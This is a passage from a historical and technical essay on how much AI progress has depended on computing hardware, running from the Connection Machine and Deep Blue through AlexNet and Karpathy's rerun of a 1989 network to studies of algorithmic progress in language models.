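DARPA's best-known computer was the Connection Machine. Danny Hillis, a graduate student at MIT, proposed it in 1981 as a computer for AI. It had 65,536 very simple processors, each with a little memory of its own, instead of one fast processor fetching everything from a separate memory. DARPA agreed to pay up to $4.65 million for the prototypes, and Hillis's company finished them ahead of schedule. By 1994 the company had sold about 150 machines across three models.

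Scientists found good uses for Connection Machines, such as simulating the flow of fluids, but AI laboratories hardly used theirs. In 1992 Moravec spent a sabbatical at Thinking Machines, the company that made them, trying to run his robot-mapping program on a model with 4,096 processors. He tried about half a dozen arrangements but never got more than about 40 MIPS, because the processors spent too long passing data to one another. His desktop workstation already gave him 20 MIPS, so two workstations would have done as well. In his exchange with Hanson, he added that special computers for vision usually took five years to become usable, by which time ordinary computers offered the same power at a lower price.

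An unused supercomputer in a laboratory is therefore poor evidence that its owners lacked ideas about intelligence. In this case they lacked ideas about how to use the hardware, specifically how to divide their programs among thousands of processors.

Some members of Congress saw Strategic Computing as the American answer to Japan's Fifth Generation project. Japan's trade ministry had begun this ten-year project in 1982 to build parallel computers that would draw logical conclusions quickly. It hoped that such machines could reason with expert knowledge and understand ordinary language. The engineers built working machines, and Roland and Shiman say the project contributed significantly to Japan's computing infrastructure. But they also report that the American lead in AI and software grew over the same decade.

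The Japanese planners chose a method, programming in formal logic, and then designed hardware for it. If the speed of logical inference was not what held AI back, a faster machine would only have shown this sooner. The outcome is stronger evidence against their choice of method than against the value of computing power, since they might have achieved more by spending the same money on general-purpose computers.

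### Speech recognition

DARPA's Strategic Computing program met or exceeded its targets for speech recognition. In 1983 DARPA had blamed the poor state of the field on slow computers and researchers' limited understanding of speech sounds. Many researchers had tried to turn what they did know into rules for telling sounds apart, which is difficult because people pronounce the same word differently and a sound changes with the sounds around it.

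The statistical approach replaced the rules with probabilities. For each word, the program keeps tables of how likely one piece of sound is to follow another, and how likely each piece is to produce a given pattern in the recording. To recognise a sentence, it searches for the sequence of words that makes the recording most probable. It estimates the probabilities in its tables from transcribed recordings, so more recordings give better estimates but require more computing.

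Sphinx II, a speech recognition system that Carnegie Mellon demonstrated in 1992, could understand any English speaker within a vocabulary of several thousand words. It had learned from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers. It ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with special circuits that added another 100 MIPS. DARPA had expected a system with a larger vocabulary, 10,000 words, to need about 20,000 MIPS, some 170 times as much.

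Faster machines mattered, and Roland and Shiman give them part of the credit, but the main idea predated them. James Baker at Carnegie Mellon and a group under Frederick Jelinek at IBM had developed the statistical approach in the 1970s, on the slow computers of the plateau. The method still needed enough recordings and enough computing power to learn from them. This is a problem for McCarthy's view too, because the field succeeded without first getting the theory of speech that people had thought it lacked.

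### Chess, the exception

Chess programmers avoided the plateau in computing power because computer manufacturers, wanting publicity, lent them their largest machines, from the IBM 704 of 1958 onwards. A chess program tries each legal move, then each possible reply, and so on for as many turns as the computer has time for. It scores the resulting positions and picks the move that leads to the best outcome against the opponent's best replies.

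According to Moravec, the rating of the best chess programs rose steadily from 800 in 1956, a beginner's level, to over 2,700 in 1997, while the number of move sequences they could explore grew exponentially, by a factor of ten million. If search had produced the whole gain, each tenfold increase in search would have added about 270 points and each doubling about 80. A player rated 80 points above an opponent can expect to score about 61 per cent. These figures are upper limits, because programmers also collected openings and endgames, improved the scoring and found what Moravec called a handful of good ideas by trial and error.

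In 1989 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, easily beat Deep Thought, a machine designed by students at Carnegie Mellon. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) recounts how its builders then spent seven years preparing for a return match. Their machine, by then IBM's Deep Blue, lost to Kasparov in February 1996 but beat him in May 1997, when it examined 200 million positions a second. Moravec estimated that an ordinary computer would have needed 3 million MIPS to do the same, about 6,000 times the computing power that a typical AI program ran on at the time.

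Deep Blue's 1997 win over Kasparov surprised people who knew the methods well. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) admitted that after the 1996 match he had told an AI class that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players.

McCarthy (1989) was less impressed, observing in a draft paper that Deep Thought had done millions of times as much calculation as the first grandmaster it beat. After Deep Blue's victory, McCarthy (1997) described in *AI as Sport* what he thought the field had lost by treating chess as a race. Human players consider only a few promising moves, and early programs did the same, but around 1969 programmers dropped this approach and had the computer examine every move. An early Soviet program could also recognise that a move resembled one it had already rejected, whereas later programs rejected the same moves millions of times. People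 also divide a position into parts, such as the two sides of the board, and think about each separately. McCarthy predicted that on a board four times as wide, people would play almost as well as before and the programs would be unable to cope.

By McCarthy's own account, chess programs that examined every move played better, because selective ones sometimes threw away good moves. (He later learned that Deep Blue did discard some moves deep in its search.) The programmers wanted to win on the hardware they had, and examining every move was the right choice for that purpose. McCarthy proposed that tournaments strictly limit computation, perhaps to one second a move on identical personal computers, so that people could win only by finding better methods.

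Later events partly support McCarthy's views. He wrote that champion-level chess was possible with far less computation, and about twenty years later Kasparov noted that a phone could play better than Deep Blue. But phones had also become much faster, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from better methods. McCarthy also warned that examining every move would not work in Go, where a player may have 361 moves to choose from, compared with about 40 in chess. Programs did not beat the best Go players until 2016, with the help of neural networks.

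### Without a comparison group

There is no historical case of two equally good research groups working on the same problem with different hardware. Chess comes closest, because its programmers had large computers during the thirty years when most AI researchers did not, and their programs kept improving. But manufacturers chose chess partly because its programs showed off fast machines well. Anyone who generalizes from a field that got hardware because hardware was known to help it will overestimate how much hardware would help other fields. Moravec named two other fields with large computers, oil exploration and intelligence gathering, but their results were mostly secret.

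Under Strategic Computing, one agency supported several fields over the same years, so their results can be compared. Speech recognition reached its targets while vision and expert systems fell short, so money and better machines did not guarantee success. But the fields differed in how easily researchers could test their work, as well as in their ideas. Speech researchers could score a program against thousands of recordings in the laboratory, whereas engineers working on the program's autonomous vehicle had to take it out on the road.

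Individual cases are better for learning what a particular method needed. Running old programs on new machines and new programs on old ones would show how much of an improvement came from the hardware and how much from the software. But it would not show whether anyone would have thought of the new program while working on the old machine.

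## Neural networks and the hardware they waited for, 1989 to 2020

Neural networks are the best-known example of an approach that most AI researchers gave up on before it succeeded on faster machines. They also allow a comparison that chess and speech recognition did not. In 2022 a researcher rebuilt a network from 1989 and ran it on a modern laptop, first with the old methods and then with newer ones.

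### A digit reader from 1989

*Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes a neural network built at Bell Labs to read handwritten zip codes on American mail. The network had about 1,000 artificial neurons, simple units that add up their inputs and pass on a result. The researchers trained it for three days on a Sun workstation with 7,291 pictures of digits, and it then misread 5 per cent of 2,007 new ones. The training method, backpropagation, starts from the error in the network's answer and works backwards through its layers to find how much each adjustable number contributed to the error.

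Most earlier neural networks for this task relied on features that people picked out of the picture beforehand, but this one took the picture itself as input. Its designers still built in one assumption, that a pattern worth noticing in one part of a picture is worth noticing everywhere. Small detectors, each covering 5 by 5 pixels, therefore scanned the whole picture using the same adjustable numbers at every position. Researchers call this design a convolutional network.

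Le Cun, Boser and colleagues described a second version in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*. It had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 adjustable numbers, and took about three days to train. Once trained, it could classify more than 30 digits a second on a signal-processing chip in a personal computer. The hardware of the time was therefore fast enough to run the finished program, as McCarthy would have expected. But one workstation could complete only about 120 training runs a year, so searching for a better program was slow.

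### Out of favour

By the 1990s most people in machine learning had given up on backpropagation. Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped popularize the method, gave two reasons in lecture slides from January 2015, *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*. Having several layers did not seem to help networks much, except for convolutional networks and one other type. Backpropagation also worked badly in recurrent networks, which process sequences such as sentences. In slides for the University of Toronto's governing council, Hinton added that other methods worked better on the modest datasets of the time.

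LeCun stopped working on neural networks between 1996 and 2002. In the Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Oral History of AI*, he recalls a "black period" in which other researchers mocked the field. Their low opinion of it was reasonable, because rival methods scored better on the data and machines that everyone had.

### Graphics chips

A computer's main processor carries out complicated instructions a few at a time. A graphics chip, or GPU, contains hundreds of simple processors that apply the same operation to many numbers at once, which is useful for drawing video game graphics. Training a neural network is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, which a GPU does very well.

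Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, measured how much GPUs sped up training. Recent networks of the type they studied had at most about 4 million adjustable numbers, partly because training took so long. Using a desktop GPU, they cut the training time of a network with 100 million of them from several weeks to about a day. For most of the networks they timed, the GPU was 12 to 72 times as fast as a two-core main processor, with the largest gains on the largest networks.

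They had to reorganise the calculation to get this speed. When they multiplied two tables of a million numbers each, the chip spent only 0.5 per cent of the time calculating and the rest moving numbers in and out of its memory. They solved this by keeping the whole network in the chip's memory during training. Moravec had a similar problem on the Connection Machine in 1992 and never solved it.

A team in Switzerland then used GPUs to train large networks with plain backpropagation, an old method, and without LeCun's scanning detectors. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010) reports that the best of these networks misread 0.35 per cent of the digits in MNIST, the standard test for such programs. The team also needed many deformed copies of the training pictures, and considered it "next to impossible" to train networks of this size on ordinary processors.

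Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) point out in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* that the previous best result by anyone else was 0.4 per cent, and that it was seven years old. The improvement was about five digits in a test of 10,000, so the score itself is not very impressive. It matters more that a simple method from the 1980s had overtaken the complicated ones developed since.

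### AlexNet, 2012

The rest of the field accepted neural networks after the networks did well in an annual contest to label photographs. The contest used 1.2 million training pictures from ImageNet, a collection of 15 million photographs that online workers had labelled. Each program had to sort pictures into 1,000 categories and could make five guesses per picture.

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), described their winning entry in the ImageNet competition, a convolutional network with 60 million adjustable numbers, now called AlexNet. Training took five to six days on two GTX 580s, video-game graphics cards that a student could afford. The entry's error rate was 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. The winning figure came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, but a single network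 had an error rate of 18.2 per cent.

One such run would have taken between two months and a little over a year on an ordinary processor, which was 12 to 72 times as slow. Someone could have trained AlexNet once in that time, but could hardly have designed it, because the team compared many variants and each comparison required another long run. For example, they removed single layers to see whether the network needed them all.

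The design also used recent ideas, including the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a neuron that passes on positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Older neurons flattened out large inputs, which slowed learning. In a test, a small network with ReLUs reached the same training error six times as fast as one with older neurons, and the team wrote that without ReLUs it could not have experimented with such large networks. Another idea was dropout, which switches off a random half of the neurons in some layers for each training example to keep the network from memorising its training pictures.

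Krizhevsky and colleagues expected their results to improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". In the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, they report that error rates had fallen by a further factor of three by 2015, which they credit to better hardware, more layers and many technical advances. But they call the labelled dataset the essential missing ingredient. They also recall that in the year of their success the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and colleagues because it used neural networks.

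### Hinton's list

Hinton's slides of 2015 list four things that had really been wrong with backpropagation in 1986:

1. The labelled datasets were thousands of times too small.
2. The computers were millions of times too slow.
3. Researchers set the starting values of the adjustable numbers badly.
4. They used the wrong type of neuron.

Hinton introduced the list by saying that everyone had drawn the wrong conclusions about the failure. According to the 2017 reprint, many researchers had decided that training a network with many layers from random starting values was too difficult. They had mistaken a shortage of data and computing power for a flaw in the method.

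Bayesian Investor's blog post *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* (2017) considers which view of AI progress each item on the list supports. It treats the slow computers as clear evidence that progress depends on hardware, and the bad starting values as mild evidence that it depends on better theory. It counts the wrong type of neuron as weak evidence for hardware, because researchers had avoided ReLUs for theoretical reasons and returned to them through trial and error. The post draws no conclusion from the small datasets.

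Datasets also mattered, and faster computers would not have labelled the pictures in them. ImageNet needed a large supply of digital photographs on the internet and thousands of hours of human work. Cheap computers and cameras helped create that supply, but through their use by millions of ordinary people, not by giving researchers faster machines.

Hinton's figures are rough impressions, and a list of causes does not show how much each one mattered. Measuring each cause's effect requires changing the causes one at a time.

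### Rerunning the 1989 network

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, reproduced LeCun's digit reader in March 2022 and described the work in a blog post, *Deep Neural Nets: 33 years ago and 33 years from now*. The original pictures seem to have been lost, so he used the same number of digits from MNIST, shrunk to the same size. His copy of the network misread 4.1 per cent of the test digits, slightly fewer than the original did. *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets: 33 years ago and 33 years from now"* (Chameleon, 2023) has since adapted the work as a class exercise.

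Hardware alone made training about 3,000 times as fast, cutting it from three days to 90 seconds on a laptop, but did not improve accuracy. Training the old network for longer did not help much either. Karpathy then kept the network and the dataset the same size and added newer methods one after another. Finally, he trained it on about seven times as many pictures.

| Version of the network | Errors on 2,007 test digits | Error rate |
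|---|---|---|
| Copy of the 1989 network | 82 | 4.1% |
| With a newer measure of error during training | 87 | 4.4% |
| Also with a newer rule for adjusting the numbers | 72 | 3.6% |
| Also with training pictures shifted by up to a pixel | 43 | 2.2% |
| Also with dropout and ReLUs | 32 | 1.6% |
| 1989 methods with seven times the pictures | 54 | 2.7% |
| All the newer methods with seven times the pictures | 24 | 1.25% |

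The newer methods cut the number of errors from 82 to 32, or about 60 per cent, without any extra data. Luck could explain a difference of ten errors or so, and Karpathy was watching the test score as he worked, which may have made the final figures look slightly better than they should. But the drop is too large to be explained by these factors.

The newer methods needed almost four times as much training, so the best version would have taken nearly 12 days in 1989. Based on the number of passes through the training pictures, training all five versions on the original dataset would have taken about four weeks on LeCun's workstation. Someone who already knew what to change could have made the whole improvement with the hardware of the time, which supports McCarthy's view of the old computers.

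Karpathy knew what to change, though, because other people had spent 33 years finding out. Even so, some of the modern techniques he tried gave no substantial gain. Each failed attempt took him minutes and would have taken a researcher in 1989 several days.

The ReLU result also shows that a good idea can look useless on a small machine. ReLUs had made AlexNet's size practical, but they made no substantial difference when Karpathy put them into the 1989 network without dropout. A careful researcher who tested them on the digit reader in 1989 would have had no reason to keep them. Karpathy says much the same of residual connections and layer normalisation, two later inventions that mostly help to keep the training of very large networks stable. People could hardly have recognised the value of such scale-dependent improvements before they had machines that could train large networks. This is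 better evidence that hardware helps discovery than the 3,000-fold speed-up is.

Karpathy concluded that further gains would require a larger network, and that even if he had taken his modern knowledge back to 1989, he would eventually have needed a bigger computer. By 2022, vision networks had about a million times as many parameters as LeCun's and did about ten million times as much calculation per image.

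### Ten times the computer, in 2011 and after GPT-3

Karpathy said in May 2024 that around 2011 progress had seemed to depend mainly on better methods, and that he would not have been sure what to do with a computer ten times as big (quoted in Willison 2024). The paper on GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, changed his mind. It described how simply training a bigger model improved performance on a wide range of practical tasks. By 2024 he "would know exactly what to do" with the bigger computer, and would then ask for more.

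Some researchers did know how to use more hardware in 2011. Cireşan's team was already setting records with GPUs, and a year later Krizhevsky and colleagues were openly waiting for faster ones. Karpathy's memory probably describes most of the field, which did not yet have a method that kept improving with size. A group with such a method can use ten times the hardware immediately, while a group without one can only run more of the same kind of experiments.

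Whether more hardware speeds up AI research therefore depends on the period. In the 1990s, ten times the computing power would probably have done little for neural networks by itself, since Hinton thought computers were millions of times too slow and the large datasets did not exist. Around 2010, graphics chips gave researchers about ten times the computing power, or somewhat more, and this had a very large effect because the other things neural networks needed were nearly in place. After 2012, researchers could quite reliably get better results by using more computing power. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calculated that one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much computing power as the well-known model of 2012.

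However, Karpathy's comments on GPT-3 are mostly about a known method working better on a larger machine. He called better algorithms a bonus at that point, "possibly not forever". That is different from claiming that bigger computers help people find better algorithms. GPT-3 also depended on the transformer, a network design from 2017, so computing power alone did not cause the change he described.

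### "The Bitter Lesson"

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn by trial and error, drew a general rule from this history. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that the most effective AI methods in the long run are general ones that use more and more computation. In the pattern he described, researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first. Progress later stalls, and the breakthrough comes from others who scale up search or learning instead.

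His evidence comes from four fields. In chess, a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. About twenty years later, search and learning from self-play made earlier efforts to use human knowledge in Go irrelevant. In speech recognition, statistical methods did better than methods based on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In vision, neural networks replaced programs that looked for edges and other hand-picked features.

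Sutton argues that computing keeps getting cheaper, while researchers choose their methods as if it did not. He wrote that far more computation always becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical project. That was not true for most AI laboratories between 1960 and 1990, which had about 1 MIPS throughout. A researcher who followed Sutton's advice in 1960 could have waited an entire career for a powerful enough machine. His claim fits the decades after 1990 much better.

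Sutton's choice of cases is a more serious problem. He drew his conclusion from fields in which a general method had won, and did not count the general methods that people scaled up without success. Japan's Fifth Generation project, for example, pursued fast logical inference, which its planners also regarded as general. A fair test would be to list the approaches people were pursuing in a field at some early date and check which benefited from more computing. The economist Brad DeLong accepts that Sutton has been right so far, but asks where the rule stops holding and suggests that there may be a different lesson to learn beyond that point (DeLong 2025, *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*).

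The methods that won also contain a good deal of human knowledge. Le Cun and colleagues wrote in 1989 that a network can generalise well only if its designers build in some knowledge of the problem. Krizhevsky and colleagues said that even a dataset as large as ImageNet could not specify the task completely, so their model needed "lots of prior knowledge". Sutton himself mentions that modern vision networks use convolution. He could reply that this is very general knowledge, since it applies to pictures of anything, and that networks need less of it as they grow. One of Karpathy's failed attempts fits that reply. He replaced the convolutional digit reader with a small transformer, which has less built-in knowledge of pictures, and could not match the original at that size.

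In his essay, Sutton writes mainly about which methods succeed and says little about how people find them. He does say that the hand-built approach proved a waste of researchers' time once computing was plentiful and people had found a way to exploit it. Backpropagation, convolution and ReLUs were all ways to exploit it that someone had to think of.

### "The Hardware Lottery"

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, warned that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. She calls this the hardware lottery, and her main example is the "lost decades" of neural networks. Researchers invented backpropagation in the 1960s and reinvented it twice, and LeCun combined it with convolution in 1989, but the field did not widely accept deep networks until decades later.

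Hooker attributes much of the delay to the type of computer researchers had. An ordinary processor fetches data from memory through a single channel, which makes it poorly suited to multiplying large matrices. Several groups built special chips for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, but there was no consumer market to pay for their development. Video games provided that market for GPUs, which researchers could then use for neural networks.

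One of Hooker's comparisons shows how much the type of hardware matters. Ranzato, Monga and colleagues (2012), in *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, trained a large network on 10 million images using 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores. A year later, Hooker notes, another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs. GPUs can also be slower, as when Karpathy's version of the 1989 network took longer to train on a powerful modern GPU than on his laptop's main processor, because the network was tiny and took in one picture at a time.

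Software also favoured some ideas over others. Lisp and Prolog, the main languages of AI until the mid-1990s, suited programs that reasoned with logical rules but were awkward for neural networks. Hooker thinks this helped keep the rule-based approach popular for so long. LeCun (2019) likewise says in *Deep Learning Hardware* that the available hardware and software greatly influenced neural network research.

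Hardware was only part of the cause of the lost decades. Hinton's list includes two poor technical choices, and Karpathy's rerun suggests that researchers could have more than halved the 1989 network's errors using the workstation they had. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether a particular idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

In "The Hardware Lottery" (2020), Sara Hooker expected that as chips became more specialised, it would get even harder to pursue ideas that didn't suit them. Capsule networks, proposed in 2017 to correct some weaknesses of convolutional networks, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips designed for matrix multiplication. A new chip cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to develop, so nobody was likely to build one for an unproven idea. Cheap, powerful hardware therefore helps some researchers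 much more than others, and giving every student the same GPU would mostly speed up work on ideas that suit GPUs.

*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about language models. Chip designers have concentrated on transformers, and this focus may hold back alternatives such as text diffusion, which generates a passage by gradually refining all of it. But the paper adds that the focus also speeds up work on whatever the chips do well. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) is more hopeful because researchers can also influence hardware design. It advises them to develop methods for chips that are not yet widely available.

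### Calling an idea a dead end

Many researchers in the 1990s would have wrongly called neural networks with many layers a dead end. Their experiments had shown only that such networks did worse than other methods on small datasets and slow machines. Hooker asks which of today's failures people would see as successes with the right hardware and software, which nobody can answer by testing the ideas on current machines.

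The revival of neural networks does not show that every failed idea would work on a faster computer. Neural networks are famous because they eventually succeeded, and there is no count of the abandoned approaches that would have failed on any machine. Anyone can defend a favourite idea by saying that the hardware is not ready, but that defence is worthless if no result could count against it.

It is more useful to look at how an idea's results change with more data and computing power. An approach that trails its rivals but narrows the gap with each increase may overtake them on a larger machine, whereas there is little reason to wait for better hardware if an approach has stopped improving. Le Cun and colleagues reported an encouraging sign of this kind in 1989, when their network handled a large, real task far better than results on small artificial problems had suggested, but most researchers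 still abandoned neural networks.

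## How much computing the successful ideas needed

We can check whether discoveries depend on large machines by looking up which machines the discoverers used. Barnett (2025) did this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* for 36 ideas behind two language models, Llama 3 from the American company Meta and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both were among the best models anyone could download when they came out, and both companies described in detail how they had trained them.

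### Thirty-six ideas in two language models

All 36 ideas concern pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next word of a text. Barnett chose ideas that the two companies had used, rather than the ones that other researchers cite most. For each idea, Barnett estimated the total compute used to train every model for the paper that introduced it, including models trained only for comparison.

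Barnett also recorded the combined speed of the chips, because some ideas need a large machine but hardly any running time. For example, a better way to split a calculation among hundreds of chips gives the same answer as the old way, so its inventors only have to run a few steps to check that it is faster. Nine of the 36 ideas took almost no calculation, but the inventors of one of the nine used hardware as fast as about 480 H100s.

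| Idea | Year | Operations used | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, which splits rare words into common fragments | 2015 | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 19 minutes |
| The transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 83 minutes |
| FlashAttention, which moves less data in and out of a chip's memory | 2022 | 6 × 10²⁰ | 22 hours |
| Chinchilla scaling laws, on how large a model to train | 2022 | 1 × 10²³ | 5 months |
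| Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several words at once | 2024 | 4 × 10²³ | 18 months |

The times are calculated for chips running at their full rated speed. Real training usually takes two or three times as long, but one well-equipped machine could still repeat all the published transformer experiments in an afternoon.

Each year, the compute used for ideas that needed training runs grew by a factor of about 2.5 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), and the speed of the hardware roughly doubled. A dollar bought about 1.3 times as much computing as the year before, so the cost of the experiments behind a typical new idea roughly doubled each year.

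Barnett then asked how many of the ideas people could have developed under a limit on compute. About half used no more compute than training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which took roughly 2 × 10²¹ operations. About half also used hardware no faster than eight H100s. Barnett concluded that such limits alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The result was inconvenient for Barnett, who thinks it is probably worth giving up some speed to make AI safer.

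### What the totals leave out

Nine of the ideas took so few operations that they would fit under almost any limit on the total. Fewer than half of the other 27 fit under the GPT-2 limit, and newer ideas were the least likely to fit. All eight ideas from 2024 used more compute than GPT-2, and seven of them used over 30 times as much. If the upward trend continues, the typical new idea of 2028 will take about 10²⁴ operations.

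However, researchers with bigger machines may run bigger experiments because they can. Barnett expects that people with less compute would run smaller tests and stop the unpromising ones earlier. A team may therefore have used more compute than its discovery required.

Failed experiments have the opposite effect on the estimate, because papers mostly leave them out. If every team really used ten times the computing it published, the number of ideas under the GPT-2 limit in Barnett's table would fall from about 20 to 15. At a hundred times, it would fall to 12. The transformer would still fit under the limit if its inventors had done fifty times as much calculation as they reported. Unreported failures therefore weaken the finding but don't overturn it, unless the ratio of failures to successes was far higher than a hundred to one.

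Barnett's limit could also work as a monthly budget instead of a single total. A team could then continue through a long series of failures, but the search would take longer. That delay matters a great deal for the speed of research, and counting the ideas that fit under a limit does not measure it.

The computing used in earlier work is harder to account for. The transformer's designers took its central operation, attention, from translation networks that other people had built and trained, and Barnett's total for the transformer leaves those networks out. Researchers can also learn which problems are worth solving by working with large machines. For example, nobody needs a better way to divide a model among thousands of chips until somebody tries to train a model that large. Some of the ideas on the list that needed the least computing would have had no purpose if every laboratory had owned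 only eight chips.

### Landmark ideas on a few chips

Sutskever argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that proving an idea does not take the largest machines. AlexNet used two GPUs, and he said that no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs of 2017, which he compared to about two of today's. Barnett gives lower figures for the transformer. Its designers reported using one machine with eight chips, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of a single H100. These cases support Sutskever's view, though he accepted that more compute helps a company build the best system, especially when all its rivals use the same approach.

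Patel replied that the transformer did not become famous immediately. People adopted it because it kept working as they tried it with more compute. Sutskever agreed. A few chips were enough to show that the transformer worked, but not that it would beat everything else at a thousand times the size.

Barnett's table gives an idea of how much computing that second step can take. In 2022 researchers at OpenAI published a way to train models to fill in a missing passage using the text on both sides of it, after experiments that took 6.6 × 10²² operations. DeepSeek's test of the same idea two years later took 8.6 × 10²².

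*The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 article from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, adds that some ideas would have been a waste of time on small models. For example, someone could have thought of training GPT-2 to reason at length before answering, but it would probably have done little for the model.

Confirming an idea also takes more computing as the largest models grow. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that training compute for notable models grows 4.1-fold a year, so a test at one hundredth of full size needs about four times as much computing each year. The computing used by the experiments in Barnett's collection grew only 2.5-fold a year. If both trends held for five years, the typical test would shrink to about a tenth of its former size relative to the full-size model. The two figures come from different collections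 of models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that researchers increasingly have to guess how an idea will behave at full size.

### Progress measured by the calendar

Barnett counted ideas without measuring how much each one helped. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used the test scores of 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023 to estimate the total gain from better methods. It did not identify which methods produced that gain.

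They started from a formula for a model's error, which falls as the model gets more adjustable numbers (N) and more training text (D):

error = A/N^α + B/D^β

A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers fit to the data. They then assumed that better methods have the same effect as increasing the model's numbers and its training text, each by a factor that grows at a steady yearly rate. If a 2020 model scores as well as a 2018 model twice its size, trained on the same text, then under the formula two years of better methods doubled the model's effective size. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the researchers can combine the two rates to calculate how fast the compute needed for a given score falls.

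"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Over nine years, the requirement fell by a factor of about 22,000. The computing used for training grew about a million times over the same period, so by this measure hardware and spending contributed somewhat more than methods did.

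Ho and colleagues were cautious about the 22,000 figure because no pair of models in their data showed a gain that large. Their approach also has trouble separating the effects of better methods and bigger machines, since both arrived together. The economist Parker Whitfill raised another problem, which Epoch AI considers potentially devastating. The formula assumes that all laboratories in a given year have equally good methods, although some have better ones. Correcting for this could make the yearly rate as much as nine times slower.

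### Taking the improvements out one at a time

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* looks for the improvements that make up the 22,000. It starts with a small modern transformer with 3.6 million adjustable numbers and replaces one part at a time with an older version. It retunes the size of the training steps for each variant, then compares how much compute the variants need to reach the same error.

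Most of the changes had small effects. The largest saving in computing, a factor of 1.87, came from moving the step that keeps signals inside the network at a steady size. A newer rule for adjusting the network's weights saved a factor of 1.67, and a newer way of marking each word's position saved a factor of 1.44. Different schedules for reducing the size of the training steps made less than 5 per cent difference.

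The gains did not multiply either. Four changes made since 2017 should together have cut compute by a factor of 3.55, but a transformer without any of them needed only 1.33 times as much. The researchers compare this to putting a Ford Model T engine into a modern car. The old engine might run worse there than in a Model T because the parts around it don't fit, so the test makes the modern engine look more important than it was.

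At this small size, all the changes the team tested, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, together cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.9. Including other people's estimates for better data and a few other improvements raised the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

### Two ideas that pay off more on bigger machines

The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. An LSTM processes a text one word at a time, updating a summary of the text so far. A transformer can directly use every earlier word in the passage and calculate which ones matter for predicting the next. During training it can also process all the words in a passage at once, which suits GPUs.

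Some error remains however good the model is, because nobody can predict text perfectly. For the rest, the researchers fitted these curves, where C is the training compute:

- LSTM: 39.7 × C^−0.067
- Transformer: 86.2 × C^−0.093

Ten times the compute therefore cuts this part of the error by 14 per cent for an LSTM and 19 per cent for a transformer. According to these curves, each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the ratio between the compute it uses and the compute a transformer needs to reach the same error.

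The middle column of this table gives the team's results. The last column shows a made-up idea that gains from size just as the transformer does but is ten times weaker at every size.

| Size of the comparison | Compute saved by the transformer | Compute saved by the weaker idea |
|---|---|---|
| Small test | 7.9 times | 0.8 times |
| Larger test | 29 times | 2.9 times |
| Notable models of 2017 (projected) | 77 times | 7.7 times |
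| Notable models of 2023 (projected) | 352 times | 35 times |

Someone who tried the weaker idea in the small test would find that it needed about a quarter more compute than the LSTM and would reasonably drop it, even though by 2023 it would have cut the compute needed by a factor of 35. The transformer beat the LSTM even in the small test, but the margin was a poor guide to how much compute it would later save.

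The second idea concerned how to divide extra training compute between making a model larger and training it on more text. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI, led by Jared Kaplan, recommended using most of it to make the model larger. Under their formula, a team with 100 times the compute would make its model about 29 times as large and train it on 3.5 times as much text. Researchers at DeepMind found in 2022 that size and text should grow equally, by about ten times each in this example. They named their demonstration model Chinchilla.

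The two recipes are about equally good at the sizes Kaplan's team tested, which is partly why the team went wrong. By 2023 the Chinchilla recipe was cutting the compute needed by a factor of about 3.7. Finding it took over 2,000 times as much compute as the published transformer experiments.

Together the two ideas account for a factor of about 1,300. The other improvements multiply that by 2.6, for a total of 3,360 by 2023. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the two ideas make up 88 per cent of the total. Methods seemed to improve steadily, but most of the progress may therefore have come from two discoveries that became more valuable as computing power grew.

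Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026), which uses an earlier version of the same estimates, puts the improvement in methods between 2017 and 2025 at 21,400-fold, given the actual growth in compute. If compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, the improvement would have been only 155-fold, nearly all of it from the transformer.

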